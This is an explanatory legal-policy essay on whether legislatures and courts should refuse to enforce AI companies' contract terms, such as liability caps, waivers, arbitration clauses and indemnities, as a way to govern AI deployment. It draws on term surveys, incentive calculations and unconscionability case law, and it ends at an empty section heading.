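# Refusing to enforce contract terms as a way to govern AI deployment

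## Contracts, enforcement and the companies in the AI supply chain

Almost everyone who uses a commercial AI system, and almost every business that builds a product on one, does so under a contract. The contract allocates the loss when the system goes wrong, limits what people may do with it, and often determines where they can bring a complaint. Governments that want to influence how companies deploy AI usually think first of regulation, such as licences, safety standards and fines. They also have an older method, because legislatures and judges decide which contract terms courts will enforce. An invalidity rule is any rule under which a court will not enforce a contract term, even if the parties signed it.

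In September 2023 the computer scientist Moshe Vardi called on legislatures to nullify every click-through agreement, meaning any contract that a user accepts by clicking a button. *To Regulate Tech, Nullify Click-Through Contracts*, a column for Communications of the ACM, answers free-market objections to interference with contracts by arguing that government is already involved in all of them because it enforces them, and therefore "should have a say in deciding which contracts are enforceable". The column questions whether click-through contracts deserve that enforcement, since hardly anyone reads them and nearly all contain a liability waiver, a term giving up the right to sue for some kind of harm. Microsoft's licence ran to more than 15,000 words in 2020. A buyer can leave a car dealership with a new car after signing only the title-transfer forms, so Vardi sees no reason why a laptop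 should need a contract of that length.

It is hard to dispute that the state may choose which contracts to enforce, but it does not follow that it should refuse to enforce these ones, or all of them. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), the contract for individual users of ChatGPT, limit the company's liability, but they also ban illegal and harmful uses and transfer to the user whatever rights OpenAI has in the system's output. Nullification would remove all three provisions. A rule aimed at click-through contracts might also fail to cover these terms, since a user accepts them by using the service, with or without a click.

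Several legal scholars propose other ways to decide which terms courts should enforce. Hoffman (2023), in *Defeating the Empire of Forms*, drafts a state law that would make most written contracts unenforceable if they are for goods or services worth less than $100 or for open-ended jobs paying under $15 an hour. Customary rules and the state's commercial law would govern the deal instead. The law would presumably cover free chatbots, unless courts counted the value of the user's data toward the $100, a question Hoffman leaves to litigation. Fortnow and Kim, in *Contract and Commercial Law Challenges with AI Products and Services*, would stop courts from treating AI companies' service terms as contracts and would enforce only the provisions on licensing and use. Kar and Yu (2025), in *The Contractual Death and Rebirth of Privacy*, offer a method for separating, sentence by sentence, privacy-policy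 text that adds enforceable terms from mere boilerplate.

### How a term gets its force

A contract is an agreement that creates rights and duties the law recognises. Most people keep their contracts without going to court. When one side breaks a contract, the other can sue, and the court can order the loser to pay. If the loser still refuses, public officials can seize property to satisfy the judgment, and only this last step puts the state's power behind a private promise.

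AI companies mostly use their service terms to defend themselves against claims. Suppose a user pays OpenAI $20 a month for a chatbot for a year, then relies on a wrong answer and loses $20,000. OpenAI's terms exclude lost profits and cap its total liability at $100 or the fees for the service over the previous twelve months, whichever is greater, which here is $240. To rely on the cap, OpenAI does not have to show that it took care. It only needs a judge, or the private arbitrator to whom the terms send most disputes, to apply the clause.

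If the judge refuses to enforce the cap, OpenAI loses that defence, but the user must still prove under the ordinary law that OpenAI owes the money. The same applies to a waiver. Hoffman's draft statute bars enforcement "by way of action or defense", so it covers contract terms used to bring a claim as well as those used to defend against one.

Nearly all of these documents are standard-form contracts, which one side writes for many customers who can only accept or decline them. The usual reason for enforcing a contract, that both sides chose its terms, fits them badly. Radin made this mismatch a central theme of a 2016 lecture at Oxford. *Consumer and Online Licensing* notes that even Chief Justice John Roberts has admitted to not reading such contracts, but it says they are unlikely to disappear entirely from US law in the foreseeable future.

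Hoffman concedes that users do not choose the background law either, a point that proposals like Vardi's must address. Taking away the company's form replaces its terms with ones written by legislators and judges, which users accept on the same take-it-or-leave-it basis. The case for removing the form therefore has to rest on the public rules being better, or at least on their being written by someone accountable. Vardi makes this case, asking for laws made democratically by legislatures in place of licences written by technology companies.

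### What happens to a bad term

Clark's *Void Voidable And Unenforceable Agreements*, part of an old treatise on contract law, gives the usual definitions of three kinds of defective agreement. A void agreement has no legal effect. A voidable contract binds one side but lets the other affirm or reject it, as a child who signs a contract often can. An unenforceable contract is valid, but nobody can sue on it. The textbook example is an oral sale of land, because the law requires such a sale to be in writing.

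An individual contract term can be void, voidable or unenforceable. A void waiver never binds the user, so there is nothing to cancel. A voidable waiver stands until the user rejects it. Someone who voluntarily keeps an unenforceable promise usually cannot undo the result. Judges and legislators use the three words inconsistently, so a term's legal effect depends on what the rule requires the court to do.

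When a court refuses to enforce a contract term, a default rule takes its place, meaning a rule that applies only if the contract does not say otherwise. In Vardi's example of a car sale, a buyer who signs only the title forms still has rights under such rules. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that every US state has adopted at least in large part, requires goods from a merchant to be fit for their ordinary purposes even if nobody mentioned it. A seller can remove this protection with a conspicuous notice that the goods come "as is", and OpenAI provides its services "as is".

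Fortnow and Kim point out a further difficulty for AI, which is that the relevant part of the code covers goods. An AI system inside a car falls under it fairly easily, but a chatbot on a website may count as a service, to which courts apply the code only by analogy, if at all. This matters because striking out an "as is" clause helps a user only if a warranty would otherwise apply.

A mandatory term is a right or duty that the law writes into a contract and the parties cannot remove. Katz and Zamir, in *Substituting Invalid Contract Terms*, observe that most mandatory rules allow departures in only one direction. An employer may pay more than the minimum wage but not less. A few allow none, so a court will not force a person to perform personal services, however clearly the contract requires it. Every mandatory term therefore contains an invalidity rule, because it invalidates any clause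 that contradicts it and supplies the replacement.

A court must also decide how much of the contract to discard. It can refuse to enforce any of it, or it can use severance, striking out the invalid term and enforcing the rest. Companies try to settle this in advance. OpenAI's terms generally provide that an invalid portion still applies "to the maximum extent permissible" and that everything else stands. The exception is that if striking out part of the arbitration terms would let users bring a class action or class arbitration, the entire dispute section becomes unenforceable. Presumably the company would rather face a class action in court than before a private arbitrator.

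The phrase "maximum extent permissible" can benefit a company that writes an unlawful term. Katz and Zamir give the example of a contract that charges a customer $30,000 for breaking it. Ordinary law would award the supplier $10,000, and a court would allow an agreed sum of at most $20,000. A court that strikes out the $30,000 charge can award $10,000 or $20,000, or it can penalize the supplier for overreaching by awarding nothing. With its wording, OpenAI asks for the equivalent of the $20,000. Where courts grant such requests, a company risks little by writing an unlawful term, since at worst it ends up with the harshest lawful one.

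### Withdrawing help and commanding conduct

Nullification, which Vardi presents as a way to regulate technology, is not regulation in the usual sense. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes regulation as prescribing how the regulated should act. A licence requirement forbids a company to operate without permission, a safety standard sets how a product must perform, and a fine punishes a breach. Under an invalidity rule, the company may go on as before, and it may usually leave the void clause in its terms unless another law penalises that. The state acts only when two parties are in a dispute and one of them relies on the clause.

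Invalidity rules are inexpensive to run because they need no agency, no inspectors and no technical standard that goes out of date with the next model. But they depend on people who have been harmed, know it, and are willing to sue. The whole approach also depends on a separate claim, that companies take more care once they can no longer count on their waivers.

On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits accusing OpenAI of a range of illegal activities (Bernard and Hendrix 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). An attorney general who sues for the state has not accepted ChatGPT's terms of use, so the case does not begin with an argument over whether a waiver is valid.

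Companies also have limited power to contract around direct regulation. According to *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), companies can divide tasks and liability between themselves by contract, but they cannot change the role that the Act and the facts assign to each. By contrast, parties can often contract out of much of ordinary liability law, and rules that invalidate contract terms limit their ability to do so.

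US law has three main tools for limiting contract terms. The doctrine of unconscionability lets a judge refuse to enforce terms that are unfairly one-sided and that one party obtained unfairly. Statutes and public-policy rules void particular kinds of clause, such as some liability waivers, because enforcing them would harm an interest the law protects. Mandatory terms add rights and duties that no clause can remove.

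### Who signs what

Hopkins and Klyman (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, define AI supply chains as networks of outsourced models, data and tooling through which several entities develop and distribute AI. The main roles for contract purposes are the developer, which makes the system; the deployer, which puts it to use; the user; and the outside person whom the system affects, whom Reed and colleagues call the recipient.

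A travel agency might build a booking assistant on OpenAI's models. The assistant would be an AI agent, a system that takes actions for a user, in this case reserving rooms and writing to hotels.

The agency's contract with the developer is OpenAI's Services Agreement for businesses. The May 2025 version lets the agency build the models into its own product and offer that product to the public. In return, the agency is responsible for everything its customers do through the product, and it is "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs". Each side also gives an indemnity, a promise to cover the other's losses or legal liability. OpenAI's indemnity covers claims that its services infringe someone's intellectual property. The agency's is broader, covering third parties' claims related to its application, its content, or its use of the services in breach of the agreement.

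The agency writes the terms of its contract with the traveller who uses the assistant, and it can include the same disclaimers there. OpenAI is not a party to that contract, and the traveller has probably never seen the Services Agreement.

If the traveller uses ChatGPT instead, they contract directly with OpenAI, which is both developer and deployer. The traveller agrees to check the output before using it and to bear the risk of relying on it. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026), an analysis of AI providers' terms, uses OpenAI's to show how a provider can give users ownership of the output along with the duty to evaluate it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes separate terms for individual plans and commercial customers. Other documents may also apply. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, cover both consumers and businesses and prevail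 over the main contract where the two conflict. A court that strikes out a clause in one document may therefore have to check whether another contains a similar clause.

Each contract reaches only the next company or person in the chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses Cobbe and colleagues' term "accountability horizon" for how little anyone can see of the chain beyond their own contractual partners. This limit matters because, as Reed and colleagues note, developers know how their models fail but not how they will be used, while users know the uses but may never hear of the failures.

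Now suppose the assistant wrongly reports a hotel to a booking site as fraudulent, and the site removes the listing. The hotel's owner has no contract with OpenAI, the agency or the traveller. Third parties can also suffer much worse harm than a lost listing. A lawsuit described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* alleges that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then drew up a plan to help her murder him. Her accepting the terms of use would not mean that he had accepted them.

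A contract can benefit people who never agreed to it. OpenAI's consumer terms, for example, extend the liability limits to its affiliates, suppliers, licensors and distributors. But as a rule a contract cannot take away such people's rights, so the hotel owner faces no waiver, liability cap or arbitration clause in a claim against OpenAI or the agency. The owner's rights come from statutes and from tort law, which covers wrongful harm even between strangers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, to manufacturers of defective software. However, a lost listing is a type of business loss that product liability law generally doesn't cover.

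Voiding the waivers that users sign would not directly help the hotel owner, because no waiver blocked the owner's claim. The contracts between companies in the supply chain still affect who finally pays. If the owner sues OpenAI and wins, OpenAI can demand repayment from the agency under the indemnity. If a court refuses to enforce the indemnity, the loss stays with OpenAI.

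## The case for governing AI by refusing to enforce terms

Vardi's call to nullify click-through contracts depends on a claim about how companies behave. In the column, which the Baker Institute republished, Vardi blames poor cybersecurity on a lack of accountability in the technology market and adds that liability waivers help to keep it that way. Applying the same reasoning to AI takes four premises:

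1. AI companies use their contract terms to move the cost of harm onto users.
2. If courts refuse to enforce those terms, the cost moves back to the companies.
3. A company that bears the cost of harm takes more care to prevent it.
4. Courts can do this without defining AI or keeping up with it.

If all four hold, a legislature could make AI safer by passing a short statute about contracts, and judges could achieve some of the same effect without a statute. We have good evidence on what the terms contain but much less on what companies do after a court strikes them out.

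### How the terms move losses onto users

Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, studied the contracts of 86 generative AI products, which produce text, images, sound, video or code. They began in late 2024 with the venture-capital firm a16z's list of the 50 most visited generative AI websites, then added the products that clients of Jayaram Law, a technology law firm, most wanted to track, for a total of 101. One shut down, and they dropped 14 others, including cloud platforms on which customers build their own systems and business software sold under private contracts. Research assistants downloaded the terms between January and May 2025. At least two assistants coded each set, and the two professors resolved disagreements.

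| Term | Products (of 86) | Share | Effect on a user with a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excludes or limits warranties | 84 | 97.7% | The company does not promise that the product works |
| Lets one side change the terms alone | 83 | 96.5% | The contract can change after the user signs up |
| Rules out categories of damages | 83 | 96.5% | The user cannot recover lost profits, for example |
| Makes the user indemnify the company | 75 | 87.2% | The user may have to cover what the company owes others |
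| Waives negligence claims | 73 | 84.9% | The company's carelessness may not be enough to sue on |
| Limits the amount of damages | 72 | 83.7% | The user recovers little even after winning |
| Chooses the place for disputes | 70 | 81.4% | The user often has to go to Northern California |
| Requires arbitration | 47 | 54.7% | A private arbitrator decides instead of a court |
| Bars class actions | 44 | 51.2% | Users cannot pool small claims |

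Of the 83 products that allow one-sided changes, 76 expressly give that power to the company and not to the user.

The survey counts each product once, so a little-known image tool counts as much as ChatGPT. The figure for negligence also includes some fairly vague wording. For example, Newman and Sawicki count the line in Anthropic's terms that use of Claude is "solely at your own risk", which does not mention negligence, and many US courts want clearer wording before they excuse a company from its own negligence. Other clauses go much further, such as the one in Adobe's terms for its image generator Firefly that disclaims all liability for any actions resulting from a customer's use of the software. Nobody yet knows whether courts will enforce clauses that broad.

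Of the 72 products that cap damages, 41 combine a fixed sum with the fees the user has paid, as OpenAI does with its "greater of" formula. Another 24 use the fees alone, and seven use a fixed sum between $50 and $500. A cap equal to the fees is zero for someone on a free plan. Newman and Sawicki suspect that many companies add a fixed sum because a court might reject a cap of zero.

These terms limit users more in combination than any one of them does alone. Newman and Sawicki describe a hypothetical user whose contract contains only the terms that appear in more than half of the products' contracts. This user cannot go to court, sue for negligence or rely on promises made outside the contract. Even if the user wins in arbitration, the award will probably not exceed $100.

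Most users would probably be more surprised by the indemnities. Of the 75 products whose terms include one, 60 let any use of the service trigger it. Newman and Sawicki imagine a jury ordering an AI company to pay $300,000 because ten of its system's outputs infringed copyright. US law allows damages of $30,000 per work even for innocent infringement. The company could then demand the $300,000 from the user who typed the prompts. It might hesitate to bankrupt its customers, but if it went bankrupt, a trustee with a duty to collect money for its creditors might not. Only two products, Adobe Firefly and SummarizeBot, promise in some circumstances to indemnify users when an output infringes someone's copyright. OpenAI's consumer terms are milder than most because OpenAI requires an indemnity only from businesses and organisations.

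Some of the findings favour users. Arbitration clauses and class-action waivers are less common in the AI products' terms than in Andrea Boyack's earlier survey of 100 online companies in other industries, where 66% of contracts required arbitration and 65% barred class actions. Of the 47 AI products with an arbitration clause, 36 still allow some claims in court, and 31 of those let users go to small-claims court. Of the 36 products that allocate the costs of a dispute, 21 split them in some way and only one expressly puts them on the user. Only ten products shorten the time users have to bring a claim, and 57 of the 86 products (66.3%) leave users with whatever copyright exists in the output.

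These concessions mostly concern where a claim is heard and who owns the output. For instance, a small-claims court can hear a $2,000 dispute, but a valid $100 liability cap still applies there.

A smaller study, *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), reached similar conclusions about the best-known services. It examined the terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat as they stood on 6 November 2025, from the position of an EU consumer. All six companies disclaimed any assurance about quality, even to paying customers. They also made users responsible for the outputs, although users have no control over how the model works and little information about it. The pattern goes back to the first months after ChatGPT's release. *Private Ordering and Generative AI* (Edwards, Szpotakowski and colleagues, 2024) examined terms in early 2023 and found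 that AI companies presented themselves as neutral intermediaries, much like search engines, even though their systems generate the content.

Companies also rely on these terms when someone sues. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after discussing his suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. Asianet Newsable reported that OpenAI also cited its liability clause and Adam's "unauthorized use". The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, found it amazing that OpenAI would accuse Adam of breaking its terms by using ChatGPT the way OpenAI had programmed it to work (Carrier Management, 2025).

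A mother from Texas described a similar experience with Character.AI, a company that offers conversations with AI characters. In *Testimony of A.F*, A.F. (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had forced her family into arbitration under a contract that her son supposedly accepted at 15 and that capped the company's liability at $100. She also said that when the family began arbitration to challenge the contract, the company refused to take part. This is one side's account, but it shows how a liability cap and an arbitration clause can help a company before anyone has ruled on whether they are valid.

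### What the user still has to prove

If a court strikes out one clause, others may still block the user's claim. Suppose a court refuses to enforce the $240 cap against the ChatGPT user who lost $20,000. OpenAI can still rely on its exclusion of lost profits. If the court strikes that out too, the "as is" clause still excludes warranties, and another clause puts reliance on outputs at the user's "sole risk". A rule that invalidates only caps would therefore leave this user without compensation.

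Even if a court refused to enforce all of these clauses, the user would still have to prove that OpenAI owes the money. Apart from a warranty, the obvious ground is negligence, but US courts are generally reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, particularly between parties to a contract. They are much more willing to award them for physical injury. The user may therefore bear the cost of a bad tax answer even if the waiver is not enforced.

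Product liability is the most promising route for injured users because it can make a manufacturer pay without proof of carelessness, but it traditionally covers products, not services. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the court let product claims against Character.AI go ahead. According to the National Law Review, the court treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned specific features of its design. OpenAI has described ChatGPT in litigation as a "software based service". If a court accepts that description, it could reject product claims against OpenAI without considering the terms of use.

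AI companies have constitutional and statutory defences too. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from many claims over content that other people post, and some AI companies may argue that it covers their chatbots. According to another article in the National Law Review, Character.AI also argued in *Garcia* that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's speech. The court allowed the company to raise its users' rights but was not prepared to hold that the output was protected speech. So far these defences have not stopped the litigation. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, many of the first AI cases do not depend on Section 230, and courts are handling them under the ordinary law of product liability, negligence, discrimination and defamation.

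This uncertainty weakens but does not defeat the premise that voiding the terms moves the cost back. Most civil cases settle, for amounts that reflect what a court might do. Suppose an injured user has a 10% chance of winning $1 million. Without a cap, the claim is worth about $100,000 to the user before legal costs, which may be enough to interest a lawyer. With a $240 cap, it is worth $24. Removing the cap therefore makes the company pay to settle some claims it might well have won in court.

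A legislature can go further and create the liability in the same statute that voids the waiver. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in July 2025 would let people sue over the misuse of certain data and would void arbitration clauses and class-action waivers for those claims. Newman and Sawicki, whose August 2026 draft treats the bill as a proposal, point out that it would not void liability caps. A user could therefore sue in public court under the new federal law and still be limited by contract to a $100 award.

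### When it pays a company to prevent harm

Whether liability makes a company more careful depends on how much it expects to pay. In a hypothetical example, an AI company has 1,000,000 users, and each year its system causes 1,000 of them to lose $2,000 each, or $2 million in total. A fix costing $150,000 a year would halve the number of losses. It would prevent $1 million of harm a year, so it is worth making if users' losses are counted along with the company's costs.

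The company, however, saves money only when it avoids a payment. If every claim succeeds and legal costs are zero, making the fix would save the company the annual amounts shown in the table, which depend on how many victims claim and whether its contract contains an enforceable $240 cap.

| Victims who claim | Saving with the $240 cap | Saving with the cap void | Does the $150,000 fix pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
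| 10% | $12,000 | $100,000 | No, in either case |
| 20% | $24,000 | $200,000 | Only with the cap void |
| 100% | $120,000 | $1,000,000 | Only with the cap void |

If 20% of losses led to claims, for instance, the 500 losses that the fix prevents would have led to 100 claims. Those claims would have cost the company $200,000 at $2,000 each, or $24,000 with the cap in force.

The fix pays when

500 × claim rate × payment per claim > $150,000

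or, dividing both sides by 500, when the company expects to pay more than $300 for the average loss. With the cap void and each claim worth $2,000, this happens once more than 15% of victims claim. With the $240 cap it never happens. Even if every victim claimed, the company would save $30,000 a year by leaving the problem alone.

Removing the cap is therefore necessary to bring about the fix, but not sufficient. The percentage of victims who claim matters just as much, and it will probably be low, because a user may never find out that the system caused the loss, few lawyers will take on a $2,000 case by itself, and some users will read the void cap, believe it and give up. If courts let users bring a class action, one lawsuit could cover all 1,000 losses and raise the claim rate far above 15%, so the class-action waiver matters as much as the cap. Newman and Sawicki point out that a ban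 on class-action waivers would still leave users facing caps, exclusions and a distant forum.

The table assumes that every claim succeeds, which overstates the company's incentive to make the fix. If courts rejected half of the claims, a claim rate of 20% would produce the same payments as 10% does in the table, and the fix would no longer save the company money. Legal costs strengthen the incentive, since the company must pay to fight each claim even when it wins. Insurance weakens the incentive unless the insurer charges careless companies more.

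A company could also respond to liability by blocking questions about medicine or tax, or by no longer serving teenagers, instead of making its system safer. That may be the right result for some systems, but for others it would deprive people of help they were using sensibly. Users may also have less reason to check answers if they know the company will cover mistakes, although courts in most US states can reduce an award when the victim was careless, even after voiding a waiver.

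There is little direct evidence on how AI companies react. After Raine's parents sued, OpenAI announced changes to ChatGPT, including parental controls and alerts when the system detects that a teenager may be in distress, according to Carrier Management. The timing fits the theory, but the announcement came before any court had ordered OpenAI to pay, amid heavy bad publicity, and while the cap was still in its contract. It suggests that lawsuits can influence a company, but it doesn't show how much difference an invalidity rule would make. The eight state suits that Bernard and Hendrix describe, many of whose claims resemble those that Meta settled in August 2026, also put pressure on OpenAI, making the effect even harder to isolate.

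Newman and Sawicki give an older example of liability having a clear political effect. Internet service providers in the 1990s feared that courts would hold them responsible for their customers' copyright infringement, so they negotiated with copyright owners. The result was the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 federal law that protects providers who meet certain conditions. Newman and Sawicki think AI companies would have a similar reason to negotiate if they could no longer pass copyright risk to users. On this view, voiding terms could help produce regulation as well as substitute for it.

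### Prices and lost choices

Critics in law and economics, which studies how legal rules affect incentives and prices, accept that liability changes what companies do, but they see a waiver as part of the price. They argue that a company that has to pay for its users' losses will charge more or offer less, perhaps by ending its free plan. Some users would have preferred the cheaper product without the protection, and they can no longer choose it.

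Suppose nobody bothered to claim against the invented company under the $240 cap, and 20% of victims do after a court voids it. The company spends $150,000 on the fix and pays $200,000 in compensation for the remaining losses. If it passes all of this on, each user pays 35 cents more a year. In return, the average user avoids $1 of expected losses and receives 20 cents in compensation. That looks like a good deal for users as a group, but it is a worse one for someone who only asks the chatbot for recipes and pays the same 35 cents as someone who uses it to prepare a tax return.

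If there is no fix, the company pays $400,000 to the 200 users who claim and raises the price by 40 cents. The rule prevents no losses and in effect makes every user buy insurance. Some of the premium would go to lawyers if the example included legal costs. Users might sensibly prefer to go without that insurance. The price objection is therefore most persuasive when companies have no affordable way to reduce the harm, and much weaker when a company is ignoring a cheap precaution.

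The usual reply is that users did not choose the cheaper contract, because almost none of them read it. Newman and Sawicki cite a study by Yannis Bakos and colleagues in which only 0.2% of internet users clicked through to the terms. If buyers do not notice a waiver, a company that removes it takes on costs without attracting more customers. So competition gives companies a reason to keep adding harsh terms, even if many users would have paid 35 cents to avoid them. Some economists answer that a few careful readers can protect everyone, because a seller that cannot tell who reads must offer good terms to all. But if only two customers in a thousand read the terms, a seller seems unlikely to go to much trouble to keep them.

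This reply shows that users did not knowingly trade away their rights for a lower price, but not that the price would stay the same. Voiding the waiver raises the company's costs whether or not anyone read it, so some price increase is likely in any market where companies compete on price. A defender of invalidity rules has to argue that the protection is worth the increase, which depends mostly on how much harm the companies could prevent at low cost.

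AI companies offer better terms to customers who pay more or bargain harder. OpenAI promises to cover copyright claims against businesses and against developers who build on its models, but not against ordinary ChatGPT users. The video company Luma takes a much narrower licence over paying users' uploads than over free users' uploads. These examples suggest that companies can put a price on individual terms when they expect customers to care, but both concern copyright, and neither shows whether anybody would pay for a higher liability cap.

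A compromise would let companies limit their liability when customers knowingly agree to it. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, has proposed that a company should have to show that both sides had a real choice and actually agreed before it can enforce a term that departs from the default rule. A chatbot company might then offer one plan with full liability and a cheaper one without it. Newman and Sawicki doubt that such rules work, because companies nearly always obtain the required consent. They also worry that a clear procedure for making harsh terms enforceable would encourage more companies to use them. But their evidence mostly concerns disclosures and consent forms, and customers might give more attention to two plans with different prices.

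### Why courts need not define AI

A judge can, without knowing how a language model works, decide that a company cannot escape liability for negligence by contract. The question concerns the clause, which in an AI company's terms closely resembles the one in a gym membership. A statute that voids such clauses in every consumer contract would not need to mention AI. It would also apply to the terms that already govern most use of AI. Edwards and colleagues argued in 2024, when the first AI laws were beginning to take effect, that private terms were probably the most significant form of governance for large AI models.

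The advantage disappears if a legislature wants to treat AI companies differently from other companies. Newman and Sawicki had to decide what counted as a comparable product, and left out five cloud platforms and a company that builds blockchain infrastructure for AI agents. A statute about "generative AI terms" would need a similar boundary, and companies near it would have good reason to litigate. A general rule avoids that problem, but it also applies to gyms, airlines and photo-sharing apps, so the objection about prices has to be answered for each of those industries.

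Once the waiver is gone, the court also has to decide whether the company was careless or its design was defective, and whether the system's output caused the loss. A judge in the Raine case might have to consider what safeguards a chatbot company could reasonably have installed and how well they would have worked in long conversations. Courts regularly answer such questions with the help of expert witnesses, for example in cases about medicines and aircraft. But they do so after the harm, usually years later, and one case at a time. So the claim that courts do not need to keep up with AI is right about refusing to enforce the waiver, but mostly wrong about the lawsuit that follows.

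Invalidity rules could still help courts learn from disputes about AI. Newman and Sawicki worry that private arbitration keeps these disputes out of public view, so judges cannot develop the law through decisions and legislators do not see which decisions need correcting. The terms of 13 of the 86 products they studied require the parties to keep proceedings confidential. Refusing to enforce arbitration clauses could bring more cases into open court, where they would produce precedents on what care an AI company owes. Those precedents would also guide companies that never get sued.

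Courts would, however, have to keep up with companies rewriting their terms. For 47 of the 86 products, the company can change its terms without meaningful notice to users. After a court strikes out one version of a clause, the company can publish another within days, and a user may have to bring a new case to find out whether the new version is enforceable. A rule based on a term's effect, such as a ban on any term that reduces liability for negligent injury, is harder to draft around than a rule based on particular wording.

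### Harms that pass through no contract

Like the hotel owner who lost a listing, the victims in some of the gravest cases never signed anything that a court could strike out. In April 2025 a gunman attacked Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a woman's lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. The company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a woman whose husband died in the shooting has told a federal court that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment as a defense. These arguments concern duty and free speech. Whether existing law covers this kind of violence is still an open question, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence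 Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes, and a statute on waivers would not answer it.

Internal use raises the same difficulty at an earlier stage. A developer can use a model internally for months to write software or carry out research before it sells access to anyone. If the model damages another company's computers during that time, the developer may be liable in tort, but there are no customer terms for a court to refuse to enforce. A government that wants to reduce the risk beforehand therefore has to use another tool, such as a testing requirement.

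Open-weight models are a partial exception. Their developers publish the numerical parameters, known as weights, so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. The licence may well contain a disclaimer, which a court could refuse to enforce. That would help the person who downloaded the model, if they could show that the developer was liable in the first place, but it would not help people whom that person then harmed. The developer may not know who has a copy, has usually received no money for it, and cannot repair or withdraw copies already on other people's machines. An invalidity rule can still affect any terms that a company deploying the model sets for its own customers.

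The last gap is harm too large for the company to pay for. Suppose an AI company has $50 million in assets and runs a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year, so society would gain from spending up to that amount each year to remove the risk. But the company can lose only its $50 million, so its own expected loss is $50,000 a year, and fear of liability will not make it spend more than that. Voiding every waiver in its contracts would not change this, because the limit comes from the company's assets. Governments can address the gap by requiring insurance or proof of funds, or by imposing safety rules before the system goes into use.

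## Unconscionability: terms too one-sided to enforce

US judges can already strike a liability cap or a waiver from an AI company's terms under the doctrine of unconscionability, which courts and legislatures developed long before chatbots existed.

In the best-known case, Ora Lee Williams bought furniture and other household items on instalments from the Walker-Thomas Furniture Company in Washington, D.C., between 1957 and 1962. The company's form contract spread each payment across everything she had bought, so she owned nothing outright until she had paid for all of it. In 1962 the company sold her a stereo for $514.95, although it knew that she was supporting seven children on $218 a month. She soon fell behind, having paid about $1,400 of a total of $1,800, and the company tried to take back every item. In *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Co.* (1965), a federal appeals court held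 that a judge could refuse to enforce such a contract if the buyer had no meaningful choice and the terms unreasonably favoured the seller. It sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether her contract met that test.

The same idea appears in section 2-302 of the Uniform Commercial Code, and the New York State Senate's *Unconscionable Contract or Clause* gives New York's version. A judge who finds a clause unconscionable may refuse to enforce the whole contract, enforce it without the clause, or limit how the clause applies. The judge decides this without a jury, but must let both sides present evidence about the clause's commercial setting, purpose and effect.

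According to the official comments printed with the Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Unconscionable contract or clause*, judges used to avoid unfair clauses indirectly, for example by reading them in strained ways. In a 1937 case, a ketchup contract set a deadline for complaints, and the court held that the deadline did not cover defects that only a microscope could reveal. Section 2-302 allows judges to reject a clause openly because it is unfair. Its stated purpose is to prevent "oppression and unfair surprise", not to upset a division of risks merely because one side had more bargaining power.

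Section 2-302 covers sales of goods, so it may not apply if a court considers a chatbot a service. California's version, Civil Code Section 1670.5, copies the section word for word but extends it to all contracts, according to a 2015 appeal decision quoted by the legal research company Alexi. The California section matters well beyond the state because many AI companies choose California law in their terms.

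### How a California court applies the test

The California Supreme Court's *Ramirez v. Charter Communications, Inc.* (2024) explains the doctrine in detail. Charter, a telecommunications company with nearly 100,000 employees, required Angelica Ramirez to accept an arbitration agreement before it hired her in 2019. It fired her the next year, and she sued for discrimination, harassment and retaliation. When Charter tried to move the case to arbitration, she argued that the agreement was unconscionable. The burden of proving this falls on the person resisting the term.

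The procedural half of the test concerns how the company obtained the term. Judges look for oppression, which usually means that the weaker side could not negotiate, and for surprise, as when a company hides a harsh clause in a long document. A take-it-or-leave-it standard-form contract normally satisfies this half, but only to a low degree. Surprise or sharp practice raises the degree, and economic pressure can too. Courts look closely at employment contracts because few applicants can afford to refuse a job over an arbitration clause. If the parties negotiated freely, the term is not unconscionable, however harsh it is.

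The substantive half concerns the term itself, which must be worse than a bad bargain. The California Supreme Court has used phrases such as "overly harsh" and "unduly oppressive" to describe such terms. The court also asks whether the company has a reason for the one-sidedness beyond its own advantage. In *Armendariz v. Foundation Health Psychcare Services* (2000), the employer required employees to arbitrate their claims but remained free to take its own to court. The court held that an employer needs a reasonable justification for such an arrangement, based on "business realities". Without one, judges assume that the arrangement is unconscionable.

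Under *Armendariz*, a term must fail both halves of the test, but not to the same degree. The more oppressive the term, the less evidence the user needs of unfairness in how the company got the user's agreement, and vice versa. Under this rule, which lawyers call the sliding scale, a user who simply clicked through a form can succeed against a very harsh term, though probably not against a mildly unfair one.

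Judges assess fairness as of the date of the contract, so they cannot find a clause unconscionable because of later events that neither side had reason to expect. This initially helps a company whose product causes a new kind of injury. Once the first lawsuits over that injury become public, however, a company that keeps the same clause in its terms can hardly argue that the next such injury was unforeseeable.

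### Three other ways to escape a term

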